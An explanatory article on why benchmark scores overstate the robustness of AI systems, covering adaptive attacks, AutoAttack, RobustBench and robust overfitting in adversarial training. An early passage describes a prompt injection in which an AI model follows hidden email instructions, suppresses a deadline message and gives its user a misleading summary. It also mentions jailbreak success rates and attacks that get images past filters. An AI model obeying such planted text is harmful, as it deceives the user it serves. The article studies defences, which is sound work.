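# The limits of benchmark-based robustness claims: single test suites, missing comparisons and overfitting to known attacks

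## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

A robustness claim is a statement that an AI system keeps behaving correctly when someone tries to make it fail. The evidence is usually a rate, such as the share of altered images that a classifier still labels correctly, or the share of attacks that get a chatbot to do something its developer forbids. Researchers measure this rate by running a particular set of attacks and counting the failures. Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks and defences against them, began with spam filters and image classifiers, and many of its researchers now work on large language models.

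*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known image example, in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to see. The method works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the classifier's error, then moves every value by the same tiny amount, ε, in that direction. In the panda image, ε matched the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image file can record. The changes add up across pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, they change the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while each change stays invisible.

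The weakness persists in commercial systems. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, made subtle changes to eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked six models whether the events were real. Over five runs per photograph, the share of "fake" answers ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

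Attacks on language models mostly use words. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does both and gives the user a summary that looks normal. In a prompt injection like this one, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, aiming to turn it against its user's intent. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer forbids.

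### Threat models and attack suites

An attack counts against a robustness claim only if it stays within the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker who wants a panda image classified as a gibbon could always succeed by replacing it with a photo of a gibbon.

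For images, the attacker may usually change every pixel value by up to a fixed limit, ε. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to the network and is limited to ε = 0.031, about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Defeating that system with larger changes is informative but does not refute the claim. Researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a design rarely stays secret for long.

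The email example comes from a public competition with a quite different threat model. The attacker controls one fixed portion of one outside source, sees the whole conversation beforehand, knows which action to trigger, and gets a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers usually know less, so the competition results don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in practice.

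An attack suite is the set of attacks that a benchmark runs against a system. Many suites consist of static attacks, which are fixed in advance and stay the same for every system tested. A typical example is a file of prompts that worked on last year's models. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues also require that the attacker start work after the defence is complete and be limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker can respond to the new version.

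Static suites are popular because they take few resources to run and let laboratories that use the same suite compare their numbers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" and call for standard benchmarks. They also want researchers to try to break their own defences, because a defence has to work against attacks that nobody has yet foreseen. These two demands conflict, because a fixed test makes comparison easy by leaving out the attacker's response. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that for a security claim the second demand must take priority, so a defence should be judged by how it fares against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial cap on computing power.

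### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under every attack tried. To write this down, let s(x, a) be 1 if the classifier is right about input x after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. For n inputs and a suite A, robust accuracy is

R(A) = (1/n) × Σₓ min over a in A of s(x, a)

The minimum makes this a worst-case measure. One successful attack sets an input's score to 0, however many other attacks fail on it. Now let P be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. The suite A is only a part of P, and a minimum over a larger set can never be higher, so

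R(P) ≤ R(A)

A score from any one suite can therefore overstate accuracy against all permitted attacks but cannot understate it. The two are equal only if the suite contains a successful attack for every input on which some permitted attack succeeds.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly when there is no attack. Attack 1 makes it mislabel 100 of them, and attack 2 makes it mislabel 150. Both attacks succeed on 30 of the images, so at least one attack succeeds on 220.

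| What the tester reports | Images fooled | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 alone | 100 | 90% |
| Attack 2 alone | 150 | 85% |
| Average of the two scores | n/a | 87.5% |
| Worst attack for each image | 220 | 78% |

The model is the same in every row. The combined score of 78% can't be calculated from the 90% and 85% alone, because it depends on how many images both attacks succeed on. If they had no such images in common, the combined score would be 75%. If attack 2 succeeded on every image that attack 1 did, it would be 85%. This is why a long list of similar attacks adds little, and why Carlini and colleagues advise against running near-copies of one method. A third attack of a different kind might push the score well below 78%, and the table can't rule that out.

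The 87.5% applies to an attacker who picks one method blindly and sticks with it. A real attacker can try both and keep whichever works. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction when they equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the attack that works best against it, partly because otherwise defence A can look better against one attack and defence B against another, and nobody can tell which is stronger.

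The inequality applies to one model and one set of inputs, and it assumes correct scoring. A score of 78% would typically change by about a point in either direction on another sample of 1,000 images. Scores on a full test set also count as errors the images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, which is one reason to ask for its ordinary accuracy as well.

### What a failed attack is worth

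A successful attack shows that a classifier is not robust on one input, since anyone can run the altered image through the classifier and check the label. A failed attack could mean either that no harmful change exists within the limit or that the attack did not find one. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which one working attack is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

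Attacks often fail because they take too few steps or use a badly chosen setting. Defences can also make them fail through a side effect. Many image attacks, including the panda attack, follow the slope of the classifier's error, and some defences flatten or scramble that slope. The search then stalls even though harmful changes are still within reach. Athalye and colleagues found this effect in seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They bypassed six of the seven completely and one partially.

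Testing robustness requires a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail, because random trials can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. They suggest several checks that help to show whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack is broken. An attacker with no limit on the size of the changes should always succeed. Doubling the number of search steps should not reveal new failures. An attacker with full access to the system should do at least as well as one without it.

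Mathematical proofs can supply the missing lower bound, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that these generally covered only a specific set of inputs, and that the best unproved defences often had far higher estimated robustness than proved ones. A successful attack does not show that the idea behind a defence is worthless. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues developed attacks on thirteen defences and limited their conclusion to the original evaluations. Some version of each technique might still help, but anyone claiming this needs a strong adaptive test to support it.

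### Success is harder to define for language models

For language models, robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. The ASR that testers measure is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues describe their own rates as strict lower bounds because a motivated attacker can test many variants in private and release only the one that works.

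A rate per attempt is also an average. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries at the 0.5% rate would have roughly a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios are much easier than others, so this calculation only shows how much a per-attempt average can differ from the risk of facing a persistent attacker.

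An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image is within the limit ε and the label is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that success is harder to define for jailbreaks because "harmful" has no formal definition. Someone has to judge each answer, and the judge, often another language model, makes errors. There is also no natural equivalent of ε, because any text might draw out a forbidden answer. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a defence also has to be tested for how much usefulness it takes away. This is hard to measure because no single test covers everything people do with a chatbot.

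Prompt injections are somewhat easier to score, since the attacker often wants a specific action. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the assistant had carried out the harmful action. How well the reply hid the attack from the user was a matter of degree, and the organisers mostly used a judge to score it from 0 to 10. Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that jailbreaks are conceptually the simpler problem because a forbidden answer is wrong in every context, whereas "gibbon" is sometimes the right label.

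### Baselines, retraining and three inferences

A defence's score means little without a baseline, which can be the undefended system or a rival method. Carlini and colleagues insist on using the rival's true score, so if a rival defence first reported 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, a new defence has to beat 80%.

One defence now serves as the baseline for many others. Adversarial training means training a system on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean and attacked images. The network's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Random noise of the same size did almost nothing, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two control runs, so the attacks themselves were doing the work. But the test used the same one-step method as the training. Carlini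 and colleagues warn that such a test is likely to overestimate robustness, because a network can overfit to the attack it trains on, for instance by spoiling the slope that the attack follows. Madry and colleagues later trained on a stronger attack that takes many small steps. Their method chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

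where x is a training image, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change to the image. The inner maximum stands for the worst permitted change, which the training procedure can only approximate. A held-out attack, one that the developers keep out of training and use only for testing, shows whether the approximation was good enough.

Readers of a robustness claim tend to infer that a system which withstands one test suite will withstand other attacks, that a defence which beats a few alternatives is better than existing defences, and that a system retrained on attacks will cope with new ones. Any of these may be true in a given case, but each needs evidence beyond the headline score.

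Thermometer encoding, one of the seven ICLR defences, had all three problems. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on/off values, which leaves an attacker no usable slope. Its designers therefore built a special attack for it, trained the network against that attack, and reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then wrote a new attack that computes the slope using a smooth stand-in for the encoding. Accuracy fell to 30%. In the same study, Madry and colleagues' adversarial training without any encoding reached 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to attack. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training the network only against a comparatively weak attack.

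The original evaluation also tested images altered using a different network, with no access to the defended one. These images cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the attack with full access did. This was a warning sign, because an attack with full access should do at least as well as one without it if it is working properly.

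## Image classifiers: one standard attack suite and the attacks it leaves out

Thermometer encoding failed because it only hid the gradient that attackers usually follow, and six other defences accepted at ICLR 2018 had the same flaw. The gradient is the slope of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers, computes the gradient and changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the error. It moves the image back inside the limit ε if the change went too far, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that make this gradient useless.

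Athalye and colleagues found three versions of the problem. In one, the defence includes a step that has no slope, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable. Guo and colleagues, for example, compressed images or rebuilt them from patches of clean photographs before classifying them, and reported over 60% accuracy for the best variants. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards but computed the slope as if the processed image were identical to the original, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

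Randomness can also make gradients unreliable for an attacker, because each gradient then reflects a single random draw. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded every image. Their strongest attack used a small set of fixed patterns and left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradient over random draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0%.

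In the remaining version, a defence runs such a long chain of computations that the slope shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification, had a claimed accuracy of 46%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by using an approximate slope in place of the real one.

The two ICLR defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The designers of one claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit, a much more modest claim than the rest, because they had already run a strong attack against it. The retest measured 15%.

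Designers could have spotted many of these failures in their own results. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step attack, random guessing within the limit should not find images that fool the classifier but that the gradient search missed, and a much larger limit should make attacks much more successful. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably broken.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

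The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, many designers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to fit the new one. All thirteen defences in that study lost accuracy to better attacks that used only existing techniques.

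One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to disrupt the gradient. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch which outputs survive. The error therefore forms a series of flat steps with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the error a short distance away. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the gradient averaged over 20,000 random points near each image, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had destroyed most of its benefit.

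Another of the thirteen shows how a defence can overfit to known attacks without any retraining. Roth and colleagues built a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. It can usually detect images made with common attacks, because the classifier is either unusually confident about them or changes its answer when a little noise is added. The claimed detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which cut the detection rate to 17%, or 10% for a more elaborate version of the detector. When they also optimised the images to withstand noise, the detector caught none of them. The detector relied on patterns that existing attacks produce but a new attack can avoid.

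Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Anyone comparing dozens of defences would therefore need an expert to spend weeks on each one.

### AutoAttack

An automatic test can still catch many of the failures that come from careless testing. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated scores to two weaknesses in how researchers used PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a bad choice can stall the search. It also usually maximises cross-entropy, a measure of error that depends on how large the classifier's scores are. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it makes the classifier look almost certain of every answer, and the slope that PGD follows then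 rounds to zero in computer arithmetic.

Their suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows. It keeps the current step size only if at least 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the error. After each reduction it continues from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD with a new measure of error, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), tries to push each image towards nine likely wrong labels in turn.
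- FAB looks for the smallest change that gets the image a wrong label.
- Square Attack sees only the classifier's output scores. It searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image, so a useless gradient makes no difference to it.

In its basic form, the new measure is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. The top of the fraction is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Multiplying every score by the same number multiplies the top and bottom equally and cancels out, so a classifier can no longer defeat the attack by inflating its scores.

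Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and used the same values for all datasets and models. Fixed settings matter because designers have little reason to tune attacks well against their own defences. An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, which is the worst-case rule R(A) from the previous section.

The table below gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the models Croce and Hein tested. Carmon et al. used adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, while Atzmon et al. and Pang et al. proposed other training methods.

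| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
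| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The choice of attack makes only a moderate difference for the two adversarially trained models at the top, but it can determine the result for the others. Someone who tested the Pang model only with the cross-entropy attack would report 89.48% accuracy under attack for a classifier with no robustness. FAB did not lower the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, which stayed at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images.

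Robust accuracy in the retest was below the published figure for 48 of 49 models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, including 8 where it was more than 30. For the remaining model, the retest result was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test that used 180 restarts and far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models with an adapted version of the suite. All nine scored lower than published, seven of them by more than 10 points. Small differences mean little because some of the original papers tested only a sample of the images and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models themselves, but neither reason can account for a drop of 30 points.

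The retest also changed the ranking of the defences. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the two with the highest published scores fell from 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.45% and 26.93%. Both were then below the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which scored 44.04% in the retest. Five other models also went from above this baseline in the published scores to below it in the retest.

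Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

A fixed suite encourages designers to build defences that happen to withstand it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test and adds several safeguards. Every entry on a given list faces the same threat model. The attacker has full access to the classifier and may change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Separate lists cover a limit on the overall size of the change and ordinary image damage such as blur. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' numbers.

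They also restrict which models can enter. A classifier must have usable gradients, must give the same output every time it sees the same image, and must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Each rule roughly excludes one of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients, but together they also exclude any randomised defence that works. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the leaderboard, but preferred reliable scores on fewer kinds of defence. They said they would relax the rules if a dependable standard test for the excluded defences appeared.

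For models that do qualify, AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the three gradient-based attacks. As with thermometer encoding, the gradients may be unreliable if an attack that doesn't use them is more successful than those that do. The warning was inspired by results on the k-Winners-Take-All defence. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%, and much of the drop came from Square Attack. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues measured 0.16% on a different network with the same defence, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but both are far below the standard suite's 18.50%.

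The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. Anyone can submit a stronger attack. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

Croce and colleagues warn that "a good performance on our benchmark does not guarantee the safety" of a model in real use, because small pixel changes and common image damage may not represent what attackers do. The benchmark also provides little evidence about the commercial systems that people now use to interpret images. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and found that the altered pictures also misled six commercial systems. The attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time when the aim was to make a system misidentify a person or to get sexual images past a filter.

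### The leaderboard in 2026

In March 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. By April 2026 the leading model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. It therefore labels about 20% of the test images correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly after an attack within the limit.

The designers trained this model with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from this leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard seems to have added little from the last two years of research.

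The second-place model shows why the extra column is useful. It uses MeanSparse, which adds one operation to a network that someone else has already trained. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 model raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a new record. An adaptive attack that uses a smooth approximation of the added operation to compute gradients then cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original model. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists AutoAttack scores of 42.67% for the original model and 44.78% with MeanSparse, but the adaptive attack cut the latter to 42.25%, again below the original. These corrections are much smaller than those of 2020.

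AutoAttack still finds failures that a single attack misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that eleven ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench score 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD alone. One of these models scores 48.4% under PGD and another scores 46.0%, but under AutoAttack they score 42.4% and 43.1%. With only 1,000 test images, the reversed order is weak evidence that the second model is better, but the first model's lead under PGD clearly can't be trusted either.

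Defences that the rules exclude remain harder to judge. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, replaced ordinary artificial neurons with units that rotate and pull on their neighbours, starting from a random state. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, they measured 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 71.29% for the best comparable rival. When they instead used images altered, without access to the new model, to fool an ordinary network, accuracy fell to 70.59%, which is the same warning sign as with thermometer encoding. An attack needs to succeed only once on an image, so 70.59% is the better estimate of the upper bound, and it is below the rival's published score. Habibi and colleagues disclosed this result and wrote that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the figure further.

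### Many kinds of attack at once

All these scores concern one kind of change, a small adjustment to each pixel. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack. Three limit pixel changes in different ways, two shift the positions of pixels, two alter the image in its compressed JPEG form, one changes colours, and one limits the estimated difference a person would see between the original and altered images. Each kind was tested at 20 strengths, making 180 attacks. No model had been trained on all of them.

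Raw accuracy is hard to compare across such a mixture, because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under attack P, acc(h, P), by the best accuracy any model could achieve against it, acc*(P). They call the result the competitiveness ratio and report it in two forms:

CR-average(h) = 100 × average over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

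CR-worst(h) = 100 × min over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

The true value of acc*(P) is unknown, so the estimate comes from training a small network, ResNet-18, on that one attack. Suppose a model scores 45% against one attack and 2% against another, while the networks trained on those attacks score 60% and 40%. The model's ratios are then 75% and 5%, so its average is 40% and its worst case is 5%.

The stability constant measures how abruptly accuracy changes between an attack the model trained on and another of similar difficulty:

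SC(h) = max over P₁, P₂ of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

Here P₁ is an attack covered by the model's training, P₂ is any attack in the benchmark, and s is the error rate of the specialised network, used as a measure of difficulty. The maximum covers only pairs whose difficulty differs by at most 3 percentage points. A lower constant is better, but the values are hard to interpret because a tiny difference in difficulty can produce an enormous constant. If two attacks differ in difficulty by 0.01 points and a model's accuracy differs by 49.47 points, the constant is 4,947, which is the score of one model on the leaderboard. The constant also depends on which attacks a model trained on, so Dai and colleagues compare it only between models with the same training attacks.

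The best average ratio was 67.76, and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since acc*(P) cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means that even the best model correctly classified at most 3.3% of images under its worst attack. Random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would give 10%, so every model in the benchmark did worse than random guessing against at least one attack.

This result depends heavily on how strong the attacks are. For any one kind of attack, accuracy can only fall as the limit grows, so the lowest accuracy always comes from the strongest version of one of the nine kinds, and the other 171 attacks don't affect the comparison with guessing. Those strongest versions go well beyond normal practice. The limit on each pixel rises to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and the limit on the overall size of the change rises to 2.5, five times the 0.5 that models usually train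 on. On RobustBench, good models score far above 10% at the usual pixel limit.

Dividing by acc*(P) partly corrects for this, because an attack that no network can resist also lowers the denominator. But each specialised network had to resist only one attack, and nobody has shown that a single model could match all of them. A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time under every attack, so its worst-case ratio is at least 10, three times that of the best real defence. Dai and colleagues also found that the worst-case ratio started near the level of guessing and dropped as the network trained. The average ratio is therefore the more useful guide to ordinary progress, while the worst case shows that resistance to one kind of change does not reliably carry over to larger or different ones.

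Methods that help against a single attack did not always help here. Adding a million synthetic training images improved the average ratio but generally not the worst case, and smaller networks often did better than larger ones. Longer training raised the average and lowered the worst case, mostly because of elastic attacks, which shift pixels smoothly. Robust overfitting is a separate effect, in which long training reduces robustness even to the attack used in training.

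Testing against many attacks has not become as standard as AutoAttack. In October 2025 the MultiRobustBench site still used the same nine kinds of attack at the same 20 strengths, and only on CIFAR-10. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points for ten models across several kinds of limit. That number is only a rough guide, because the best score in the "top ten" it draws on is 66.10%, well below the 73.71% that led the real leaderboard at about the same time.

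## Image classifiers: overfitting in adversarial training and the missing baseline

Adversarial training held up better than other defences in the retests of 2018 and 2020, so researchers usually compare new defences with it. But its score depends heavily on when training stops, and most comparisons published before 2020 ignored this.

### Training as a min-max problem

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the min-max formula given earlier as two nested problems. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each training image that most increases the loss, a measure of the network's error. In the outer minimization, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss small even after that change.

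Developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD. When the limit on each pixel is ε, they do the following for every batch of images:

1. Start from a random change δ, with every value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image x + δ.
3. Add a small step α to δ wherever the gradient is positive, and subtract α wherever it is negative.
4. Cut any value of δ above ε back to ε, and raise any value below −ε to −ε.
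5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually about ten times.
6. Update the weights once, using the altered images in place of the originals.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with seven steps of 2/255 and ε = 8/255. To check that PGD finds nearly the worst change, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs found many different changes with almost the same loss. The team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

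The method can still fail in two ways. The formula averages over only the training images, so a network that does well on them may do badly on new ones. And if the attack in the inner loop is weak, the network may learn to resist that attack but not the worst permitted change.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely harms accuracy on new images, so developers tend to train for as long as they can and keep the final network. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this habit harms robustness in adversarial training. They ran experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On each dataset, they limited attacks in two ways, by capping the change to every pixel or by capping the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They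 tracked robust test error, the error rate on attacked test images, throughout training.

Their main CIFAR-10 run lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, dropped to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust test error dipped to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and it appeared in every setting they tried:

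| Dataset | Limit on | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | each pixel | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | overall size (l2) | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | each pixel | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | overall size (l2) | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | each pixel | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | overall size (l2) | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
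| ImageNet | each pixel | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | overall size (l2) | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from before the error starts to rise. For CIFAR-10 with an l2 limit of 128/255, this reduces robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. The much larger ImageNet figures need more caution because Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train networks that others had released. Those results fluctuated a lot between epochs, and error on unaltered images also rose, by 13.5 and 23.1 points.

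On CIFAR-10 with the pixel limit, error on unaltered images fell from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. A developer who watched only ordinary accuracy and training error would have chosen the less robust network. Plotting robust error on images outside the training set after each epoch would have revealed the loss of robustness. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent this loss, and wider networks did better overall but had the same gap between their most robust and final checkpoints.

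### The missing baseline

TRADES, a training method from 2019 that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. The original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 54.2%, so TRADES looked like a large advance. But its published code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate dropped, close to the best moment. Rice and colleagues trained both methods to the end and recorded the best checkpoint of each, using the same attack:

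| Training method | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

Most of TRADES's apparent advance over PGD came from comparing a TRADES model that stopped early with a PGD baseline trained to the end, which puts TRADES 6.4 points ahead. When both stop at their best checkpoint, PGD leads by 1.8 points, and when both train to the end, TRADES leads by 0.8. Stopping only PGD early puts PGD 7.4 points ahead.

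Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all recent improvements on PGD training. Their detailed comparison was with TRADES, but *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that two independent leaderboards supported the broader conclusion. It also compares the training settings of 21 methods, of which only TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues stopped training early. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, varied by a factor of five. A slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, which is enough to hide a new method's benefit or to be mistaken for one.

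Poor settings can make a new method look worse as well as better. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with carefully chosen settings, it set a new record on the AutoAttack leaderboard. So the early-stopping result undermined the published evidence for TRADES but did not show that the method was useless. Finding out whether it helped required tuning both TRADES and the baseline.

The choice of attack can also distort such a comparison. Pang and colleagues tested a technique that uses fewer attack steps early in training. It raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3 to 4 points. It lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by less than 1 point, but under AutoAttack the drop was 2 to 2.5 points.

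### Choosing when to stop

The lowest errors in both tables come from checkpoints that Rice and colleagues picked using the test images. This introduces a bias, because a checkpoint's score depends partly on which images happen to be in the test set. A developer who tests 200 checkpoints and reports the best score will tend to pick a checkpoint that was lucky with those images, so its score will overstate how well it handles new ones. The comparison between two methods is also unfair if only one of them has its checkpoint picked this way.

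Choosing a checkpoint on a validation set avoids the bias that comes from choosing it on the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training, and used the results to choose a checkpoint. Its test error was 46.9%, for a smaller network than the one in the tables. Choosing on the test set would have given 46.7%. This bias of 0.2 points is far too small to explain gaps of 5 or 8 points, but it matters more when competing methods differ by a few tenths of a point, as many now do.

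Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, training each network to the end. Two penalties on the size of the weights left robust error at 53.0% and 55.2%. Blanking out part of each training image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. None matched the 46.9% from early stopping. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labelled. This lowered robust error to 40.2%, although that figure again comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

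### Catastrophic overfitting

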